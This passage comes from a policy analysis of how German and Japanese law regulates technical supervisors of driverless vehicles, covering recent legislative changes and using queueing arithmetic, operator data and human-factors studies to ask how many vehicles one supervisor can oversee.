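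That does not require Germany to give up the named individual. In Japan, a company already holds the permit and an individual serves as supervisor. Germany could make the supervision firm responsible for the service and still require it to record who was in charge of each vehicle at any moment. Staff could share the work, as long as one of them was required to make sure all of it was done. Bitkom's call for clearly assigned roles seems compatible with this arrangement, but its suggested change to the definition would not guarantee it.

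### Duties that still need an owner

Other parts of German traffic law are still written for vehicles with a driver. Bitkom lists rules on setting out a warning triangle, securing loads and children, getting help with reversing, and acting after an accident, including first aid. No provision transfers these duties to the driving system or the technical supervisor. The keeper has to arrange compliance, but Bitkom warns that manufacturers, operators and keepers have to fill the gaps with their own interpretations.

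The keeper can send someone to place a warning triangle or can install a warning device, but nobody may be close enough to give first aid in time. A clear rule could require the supervisor to call for help and guide people at the scene, which is roughly what a remote person can do. If the supervisor had to meet a driver's full duty, they could not avoid committing an offence.

Bitkom also notes that no specific rules govern how police and rescue crews deal with the vehicle or its supervisor at an incident, where there is often immediate danger. It recommends California's protocol as a model. Firefighters who find a driverless van blocking the entrance to a burning building need to know whom to call and how to keep the van from moving while they are in front of it.

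If a vehicle stops in a minimal-risk condition that endangers traffic, the ordinance requires its immediate removal from the road. Bitkom considers this excessive and would apply the rule for ordinary vehicles, which may stay on the street if they are parked safely and legally. This would avoid a tow when the supervisor can get the vehicle to move itself into a parking space. It would help little when the vehicle is stuck in a traffic lane and will not restart, because someone would still have to come and move it.

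Passenger transport law has similar gaps. It sets requirements for a driver's knowledge, behaviour towards passengers and record-keeping. Bitkom wants to replace these with duties for the operator or the technical supervisor, including audio or video contact with passengers and help in an emergency. It also wants to exempt robotaxis from the rule that hire cars must return to base after a trip. Empty return trips add traffic, and the supervisor remains responsible for the car during them.

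Finally, Bitkom proposes that driverless vehicles automatically make a short recording in an accident or a comparable event. The keeper would have to delete it once it was no longer needed for the investigation or for improving the product. The recording could show what happened on the road more clearly than the data the act already requires, but Japan's control-room recordings are more useful for judging a supervisor's decision.

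### Remote driving has its own ordinance

Since December 2025 a separate ordinance has regulated remote driving in Germany. It does not make technical supervisors remote drivers or allow them to take over the driving in an emergency.

A company that wanted to use its control room to drive stranded vehicles out of the way would also need to comply with the remote-driving rules. It could employ the same people as technical supervisors and remote drivers if they met the requirements for both jobs.

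Companies also cannot use remote driving to avoid the on-site rule for tests. A car with a remote driver still has a driver, even if the driver's seat is empty, but once the company switches on the autonomous function to test it, the rules for test permits apply.

### What the legislation of 2026 changes

Germany amended its autonomous driving law in 2026 but did not change the supervisor's role. An earlier draft had lapsed at the end of the previous parliament. In January the federal government (Bundesregierung) tried again with its *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). This broad bill was mainly about digital driving licences, parking checks and the trade in penalty points.

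The bill made three changes to the rules on automated vehicles:

- **Vehicle approval.** An EU type approval for automated vehicles, or a comparable approval that applies in Germany, can replace the KBA's national licence.
- **Terminology.** The Level 3 rules now refer simply to "automated" driving. This removes the confusing phrase "highly or fully automated".
- **Testing.** The rules for test vehicles now cover the "testing or development" of automated and autonomous functions, where they previously referred to testing stages of development.

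The EU approval makes it easier to bring a vehicle to Germany, but the keeper still needs an approved operating area and a technical supervisor. The bill did not amend section 1d, which defines the supervisor, or section 1f, which lists the duties. The new wording on testing presumably makes it clearer that a company can also test a finished system, such as one it developed abroad.

The Bundestag's transport committee then rewrote the bill's changes to the ordinance. For tests, the KBA can now grant exemptions from the general vehicle licensing regulations and from most of the ordinance on driverless vehicles, so a company no longer has to apply to several authorities. Bitkom had supported giving the KBA this power. But the committee's text expressly excludes section 16, which contains the on-site rule, so the KBA cannot waive that rule.

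The supervisor hardly featured in the debate. In the committee's report, the parties argue about parking fees, scanning cars and alcohol limits for cyclists. Bitkom published its proposals on autonomous driving in February, the month of the hearing, but its representative there is recorded as speaking about the digital driving licence. Damm asked for further changes, including to the rules on driving and rest times for vehicles without a driver, but not to the rules on who may act as supervisor. Rest times for drivers serve no purpose when there is no driver, but a supervisor can still get tired on a night shift and may need separate limits.

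The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, agreed to it on 8 May, according to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). The act is dated 12 May 2026. The current version of the ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr includes the act's changes.

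The ordinance has also been under evaluation, and on 15 April 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, sent the transport ministry a paper for the evaluation. The paper's entry in the lobbying register, *Evaluierung der AFGBV* (2026), describes a project that uses simulation to check the real test drive carried out for an operating-area approval. This could make approvals more consistent, but simulating the vehicle's driving would reveal little about how its supervisor copes. Any of Bitkom's proposals would still require an amendment, because the evaluation does not itself change the law.

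The next opportunity was the government's package to cut red tape in transport, which it sent to the Bundesrat on 14 August 2026. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026) would amend the Road Traffic Act to clarify when keepers must check the licence of someone who drives their vehicle. They would normally check it once, and again only if they had reason to doubt it. This would not apply to a technical supervisor who never drives. The bill would also modernise paperwork in passenger transport law, but it does not include Bitkom's proposal to replace the driver's duties.

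The accompanying ordinance, the Bundesregierung's *Verordnung zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), would amend 17 sets of rules, from driving licences to air traffic control, but not the ordinance on driverless vehicles. It would therefore leave the entry requirements for technical supervisors unchanged. To relieve the shortage of drivers, however, it would abolish the nationwide test of professional knowledge for taxi and hire-car drivers and let each state decide whether to require one.

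Both parts of the package were still drafts in September 2026, when Bitkom commented on them in *Regierungsentwürfe zum Bürokratierückbaupaket Verkehr* (2026). Unless legislators add to the drafts, German technical supervisors will still have to be natural persons with the same formal qualifications as before, and companies will still have to send them along on every test drive.

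## How many vehicles one supervisor may oversee

Neither Germany nor Japan limits the number of driverless vehicles that one person may supervise at once. Authorities in both countries judge each service separately. The best-documented ratio is three carts to one operation supervisor at Eiheiji.

The number of vehicles one supervisor may oversee largely determines whether driverless services save labour. At the Bundestag's hearing on the German bill in May 2021, Andreas Wagner of the Left objected that driverless services would save few or no staff costs, because others would have to work as technical supervisors (Deutscher Bundestag, *Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 111. Sitzung*, 2021). His objection is right if every vehicle needs its own supervisor, but mostly wrong if one person can look after twenty.

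### No number in either law

The German act does not limit how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee, and the supervisor's duties are the same whatever the number. The government left the limit to the ordinance, which does not set one either. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's February 2022 draft of the ordinance, the authority instead checks that the supervisor can intervene "at any time" and that the keeper's staff and equipment are suitable. In its memorandum, the ministry expects screens that show the vehicle's surroundings, a way to talk to passengers and other road users, unmistakable signals when a vehicle needs something, and controls for responding.

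The phrase "at any time" could limit how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee. Two vehicles may need a release at the same moment, so a very strict authority might require one supervisor per vehicle, which would defeat much of the purpose of remote supervision. A more sensible reading is that the supervisor must respond within a reasonable time, but the ordinance does not define a reasonable time.

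The draft lets the authority limit how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee in a particular service. The authority can attach conditions to an approval when the service needs them to stay within the requirements, such as an initial period without passengers or freight. It could presumably also allow only three vehicles per supervisor for the first six months. It can inspect the keeper at any time, and it must revoke the approval if the staff or equipment no longer meet the requirements.

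The authority should also notice when a fleet grows, because keepers must report new or replacement staff immediately and the registration office must report every driverless vehicle it registers for the area. But the draft does not require the authority to reassess the control room when a keeper goes from five vehicles to fifty.

The ministry's draft lets a technical supervisor, with the keeper's consent, use other qualified people to help with the duties. The number of supervisors may therefore be lower than the number of people doing the work. One supervisor with three assistants can handle more vehicles than one working alone.

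The draft's cost estimate assumes that a keeper has four vehicles and trains ten employees per operating area, each for about eight hours at the start and three hours a year after that. These figures are assumptions based on interviews with transport companies and operators of test routes, not staffing rules. If the ten employees each work 35 hours a week, they can keep two desks staffed round the clock, which would leave two vehicles per desk. For a fleet that small, Wagner had a point. However, the companies expected to put the job in their existing control rooms, so some of these employees would presumably do other work as well.

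Japan has no fixed ratio either. Under the Kagoshima police circular and the National Police Agency's application guide, the police judge whether the staff and shifts in the operation plan are enough for each duty.

The permit criterion on traffic disruption affects the ratio indirectly. A company can hire more supervisors to handle frequent stops, but the police may still refuse the permit if the stops hold up other road users too much.

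Adding a vehicle requires approval in Japan, so it is harder there than in Germany to increase a supervisor's workload without anyone checking. The monitoring equipment does not limit the number of vehicles, because the control room does not have to display images from all of them at once.

The closest thing to an official number is in a draft Japanese checklist for Level 4 vehicles in the restricted areas of airports, where the airport's administrator approves the operator. If a supervisor monitors several vehicles and is also the on-site responder, the draft requires the operator to assign at least two staff. The second person need not be a supervisor and can be a responder or a monitoring assistant. If the supervisor is not also the responder, the draft sets no staffing number.

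The rule sets a minimum number of people because a supervisor who leaves the control room to move a stranded baggage tractor cannot monitor the other vehicles. It does not limit the number of vehicles, so two employees could in theory look after five or fifty. The drafters intended to revise the staffing rules as experience grew.

Under the same checklist, a supervisor can be busy even when nothing goes wrong. At corners where a vehicle's own sensors cannot see enough, or where a jet engine's blast could hit it, the supervisor uses the airport's cameras and sensors to tell the vehicle when to stop and start. Bus operators must also have someone work the doors, watch passengers get on and off, and check that it is safe to leave. If the supervisor does this remotely, it adds work to every trip.

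### Ratios in practice

Many automated services in both countries still have a driver or safety driver in each vehicle. The table includes some of these services for comparison, although their staff are not remote supervisors.

| Service | Vehicles per person | Status | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiheiji, November 2018 | 2 | Tested | Remote driver |
| Eiheiji, from December 2020 | 3 | Tested | Remote operator, with an attendant in each cart |
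| Eiheiji, from March 2021 (Level 3) | 3 | Used | Remote operator |
| Eiheiji, from May 2023 (Level 4) | Up to 3 | Used | Operation supervisor |
| Tsukuba bus, 2026 (Level 2) | 1 | Used | Driver on board |
| Saga bus, 2026 | 1 | Tested | Driver on board |
| KIRA cars near Frankfurt | 1 | Tested | Safety driver on board |
| MOIA vans in Hamburg | 1 | Tested | Safety driver on board |
| Japanese airports, draft checklist | No maximum, but at least two staff if the supervisor is also the responder | Planned | Supervisor in a control room |

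The number of vehicles per supervisor at Eiheiji did not change when the service moved from Level 3 to Level 4. In principle, a supervisor who no longer has to be ready to drive should be able to manage more vehicles, but the town has only three carts and a spare.

Eiheiji is also an easy place to supervise three vehicles, because a stopped cart there can usually wait for the supervisor. Three buses on a main road might need more attention than ten such carts.

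The German projects say little about what a technical supervisor could manage, because each test vehicle still has its own safety driver.

Tokyo's planned robotaxis would be a much harder test. At Eiheiji's ratio, a fleet of 100 taxis would need 34 supervisors on duty whenever all the cars were running, as well as on-site responders. That is still far fewer than 100 drivers, but robotaxi companies will surely want each supervisor to oversee more cars.

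### The workload arithmetic

It makes sense for one supervisor to oversee more than one vehicle because the supervisor does not drive. *Forschungsbedarf Teleoperation*, from the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), calls the German supervisor's work "teleassistance", its term for remote assistance. Unlike a remote driver, who can steer only one vehicle at a time, a supervisor is free between requests.

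If each vehicle needs help once an hour on average and each case takes the supervisor three minutes, ten vehicles would take up 30 minutes of the supervisor's time every hour, and twenty would take up the whole hour.

One person may be unable to supervise nearly twenty vehicles, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. Two may come within a minute of each other, then none for the next 15 minutes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate the resulting delays. Its simplest standard model, M/M/1, assumes that requests arrive at random, that the time needed for each case varies randomly around an average, and that one person handles cases in order of arrival.

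If λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number of cases the supervisor can complete per hour, the supervisor is busy for a fraction λ/μ of the time. The average wait before the supervisor starts on a case is

$$W = \frac{\lambda/\mu}{\mu - \lambda}$$

With ten vehicles, λ is 10 and μ is 20, so the average wait is 0.5/10 of an hour, or 3 minutes. With fifteen vehicles, it is 0.75/5 of an hour, or 9 minutes. A 50% increase in vehicles therefore triples the average wait. The next table also gives the probability that a request waits longer than five minutes.

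| Supervisors | Vehicles | Time busy | Average wait | Waits over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15% | about 30 seconds | 4% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 22% |
| 1 | 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 49% |
| 1 | 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 87% |
| 2, sharing all vehicles | 20 | 50% | 1 minute | 6% |

In the last row, two supervisors share twenty vehicles. The ratio is the same as for one supervisor with ten, but the average wait falls from three minutes to one. A request waits only if both supervisors are busy, whereas if each had ten separate vehicles, one might have a queue while the other was idle. A large control room can therefore give each supervisor more vehicles than a small one can, without making passengers wait longer.

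Sharing vehicles among supervisors raises a legal question in Germany because the supervisor must be a natural person. The control room could record who accepts each request, but that would not settle who was responsible for a vehicle that nobody was dealing with. Bitkom's proposal to let a company fill the role would make sharing easier.

The model assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many vehicles are waiting. This overstates the wait, because a vehicle already waiting for a release will not normally request another. If only moving vehicles can make new requests, the average wait is about two minutes with ten vehicles and four with fifteen.

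The calculation may assume too little variation between cases. Suppose nine cases in ten are simple releases that take one minute, and the tenth is a passenger who has fallen, which takes 21 minutes. The average case still takes three minutes, but with ten vehicles the average wait in the standard model rises from 3 minutes to 7.5. Because one long case holds up every case behind it, a control room needs a second person even if the first is idle most of the day.

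A sensible control room would handle urgent cases first, even if they arrived later. For example, a vehicle on a level crossing has to come before one waiting behind a parked van. This shortens the wait for urgent cases but lengthens it for all the others. The supervisor also has to recognise which case is urgent, perhaps while talking to the passengers of another vehicle.

### When many vehicles need help at once

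The most serious weakness of the queueing example is that it treats requests as independent, when one cause can affect the whole fleet. German vehicles must stop if they lose the required radio connection, so a mobile network outage could stop all ten at once. A sudden snowstorm or a faulty software update could do the same.

Suppose the connection returns and all ten vehicles each need three minutes of the supervisor's time. The first gets help immediately and the last waits 27 minutes. The average wait is 13.5 minutes, more than four times what the model predicts for the same fleet on an ordinary day. Two supervisors who share twenty vehicles do no better, because each still has ten cases. With Eiheiji's three carts, the last would wait six minutes.

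Andrew Daw, Robert Hampshire and Jamol Pender studied this kind of problem in *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), with autonomous vehicles as one example. When customers arrive one at a time, a large service needs proportionally fewer spare staff than a small one. They found that a service loses this advantage as the batches get bigger. A company that doubles its fleet might need only a few extra supervisors for ordinary days, but twice as many in total to handle a network outage as quickly as before.

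Smaller clusters of requests will be much more common. Dix, Helmert and colleagues (2021), in a psychology article about the technical supervisor, describe roadworks on a holiday route where traffic can get past only by crossing a solid line. In Germany, a supervisor would have to approve the crossing separately for each driverless vehicle. If ten buses an hour had to cross the line, this could take up half of a supervisor's time. The keeper might do better to divert the buses or ask the road authority to change the markings.

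Vehicles that will not restart put more pressure on the staff outside the control room. The ministry's draft allows someone outside a vehicle to steer it by remote control at walking pace from no more than six metres away, so somebody has to travel to it first. A company with a single responder who can reach any one vehicle quickly may still be overwhelmed by ten. If each vehicle takes 20 minutes, including the journey, the responder needs more than three hours to deal with them all.

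Wagner also pointed out at the 2021 hearing that rural Germany still had gaps in internet coverage. The supervisor of a rural service may therefore face lost connections more often, while the responder has further to travel. Whether a ratio is safe in both town and country may depend as much on internet coverage as on the number of vehicles.

### How often vehicles ask for help

One request per vehicle per hour is only an example. The prospective keepers whom the ministry interviewed expected at least 25 reports a week for a fleet of four vehicles running every day. If each vehicle is in service for 12 hours a day, that is about one report per vehicle every 13 hours of service. They based their estimate on fault reports in existing traffic control and on a few pilot projects, and it may not include every routine release.

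But these cases would take much longer than three minutes. The ministry's training cost figures imply that it expected about 80 operating areas. On that basis, its estimate of €1.8 million a year for all the reports is about €17 per report, or roughly half an hour at its middle wage rate. Ten vehicles would produce about 34 hours of reporting in an 84-hour operating week. The supervisor would be busy 40% of the time, not far below the 50% in the queueing example, even though requests were much rarer.

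Some paperwork can wait until the end of the shift, but the draft also required the supervisor to find out why a vehicle had entered the minimal-risk condition, and whether it had needed to, before letting it continue. Doing this properly may take more than three minutes.

In November 2023 Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company in the United States, said its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, compared with the 5% assumed in the example above. Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. An assistant would have been busy 30% of the time with 15 cars and the lower share, and 80% of the time with 20 cars and the higher share. At 80%, waits would have been long unless any available assistant could help any car.

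In February 2026 Waymo told US senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, including cars that were parked or charging. If each case took three minutes, an assistant could handle at most 20 an hour, which is less than one case per car every two hours.

These ratios do not apply directly to Germany or Japan. A Waymo assistant mostly responds to requests from the car, and the company has other staff for passengers and for work on the street. A German technical supervisor must deal with the vehicle and also contact the passengers after every minimal-risk stop. Still, Waymo's figure makes it hard to argue that the technology limits one person to three vehicles.

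### What people can manage

Experiments suggest that a supervisor's performance varies with workload, whereas queueing formulas assume it is constant. The most relevant experiments, however, did not involve buses.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves. The participants redirected missiles to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance is likely to fall markedly once a person is busy more than 70% of the time.

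In the queueing example, a supervisor reaches 70% of capacity with 14 vehicles. That number is only a rough guide, because missiles carry no passengers who need reassurance and an operator cannot park one safely while dealing with another. But the missile result still gives a reason to keep supervisors well below full capacity, even if longer waits are acceptable, because an overloaded supervisor may also make worse decisions.

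The supervisor also needs time to understand each new scene. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter tested this in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 participants animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. The participants then placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their memory of the positions stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

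This experiment was about drivers taking back control, but the participants watched the traffic on a monitor, much as a supervisor does. To release a manoeuvre across a solid line, a supervisor needs to know both where an oncoming motorcycle is and how fast it is travelling. A company that expects its supervisors to decide within ten seconds is probably asking too much. Viewing the traffic from a control room can make the decision harder. BASt notes that remote drivers get a different impression of the traffic because they see it through video and other channels, and the same applies to supervisors.

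Having very little to do can also be a problem. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people watch for hazards during a simulated automated drive. As the drive went on, the participants missed more hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found the task demanding, although they had little to do.

That result supports the decision in both countries not to make supervisors watch the road constantly. It also means giving a supervisor very few vehicles is not automatically safer. Someone with three quiet carts may get bored and take longer to react when an alert comes. Varied work could help, such as checking vehicles before departure or answering passengers' questions, but only if the supervisor can stop it at once.

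None of these experiments covers a full shift in a German or Japanese control room. A supervisor who handles ten vehicles well in the middle of the morning may struggle with them at 3 a.m., so the right number may depend on the time of day as well as the road. Operators could learn more by recording supervisors' response times along with the hour and workload, and by running surprise drills in which several vehicles need help at once.

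### A legal cap or approval site by site

A guide that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 requires at least one remote safety officer for every three fully automated taxis. A German or Japanese cap could work the same way.

The main advantage of a cap is that anyone can check it. An inspector only has to count the people on duty and the vehicles on the road, and an employee assigned more vehicles than the cap allows can point to the rule. Without a cap, an employer under financial pressure can keep adding vehicles until something goes wrong. A cap would also hold all operators to the same limit and help an authority dealing with its first driverless bus.

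A fixed cap on vehicles per supervisor is hard to choose, because three might be too many for large buses on a road with level crossings and too few for delivery robots in a quiet suburb. A cap also gives manufacturers less reason to build vehicles that need help less often, because the operator would have to employ the same number of supervisors anyway. It is also hard to adjust a cap for the advantages of a shared control room, where two people serve twenty vehicles better than one serves ten.

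Companies could also comply with a cap without having enough staff, for example by counting trainees or supervisors who are running the ordinary bus network at the same time. A national rule would need to define who counts as a supervisor, whether a parked vehicle counts, and what happens when a supervisor takes a break. With those definitions, the rule would start to resemble the detailed assessment it was supposed to replace.

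Site-by-site approval is the better approach if the authority sets measurable conditions. An operator should have to state how many vehicles each person will supervise, how long a vehicle may wait for a response, and how staff will cope if every vehicle stops at once. The waiting time matters more to passengers and other road users than the number of vehicles per supervisor, because a bus blocking a junction is equally dangerous however many other vehicles its supervisor has.

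A cap still makes sense for operators with no track record. They could begin with three vehicles per supervisor and add more once their data showed short waits on ordinary days and they had successfully completed a network outage drill. This would be stricter than trusting an operator's forecast, but it would not permanently set the number based on today's vehicles.

Japan could introduce such a system through its existing operation plans. Germany could use the conditions attached to an operating-area approval, but keepers would also have to record how long each vehicle waits for a release.
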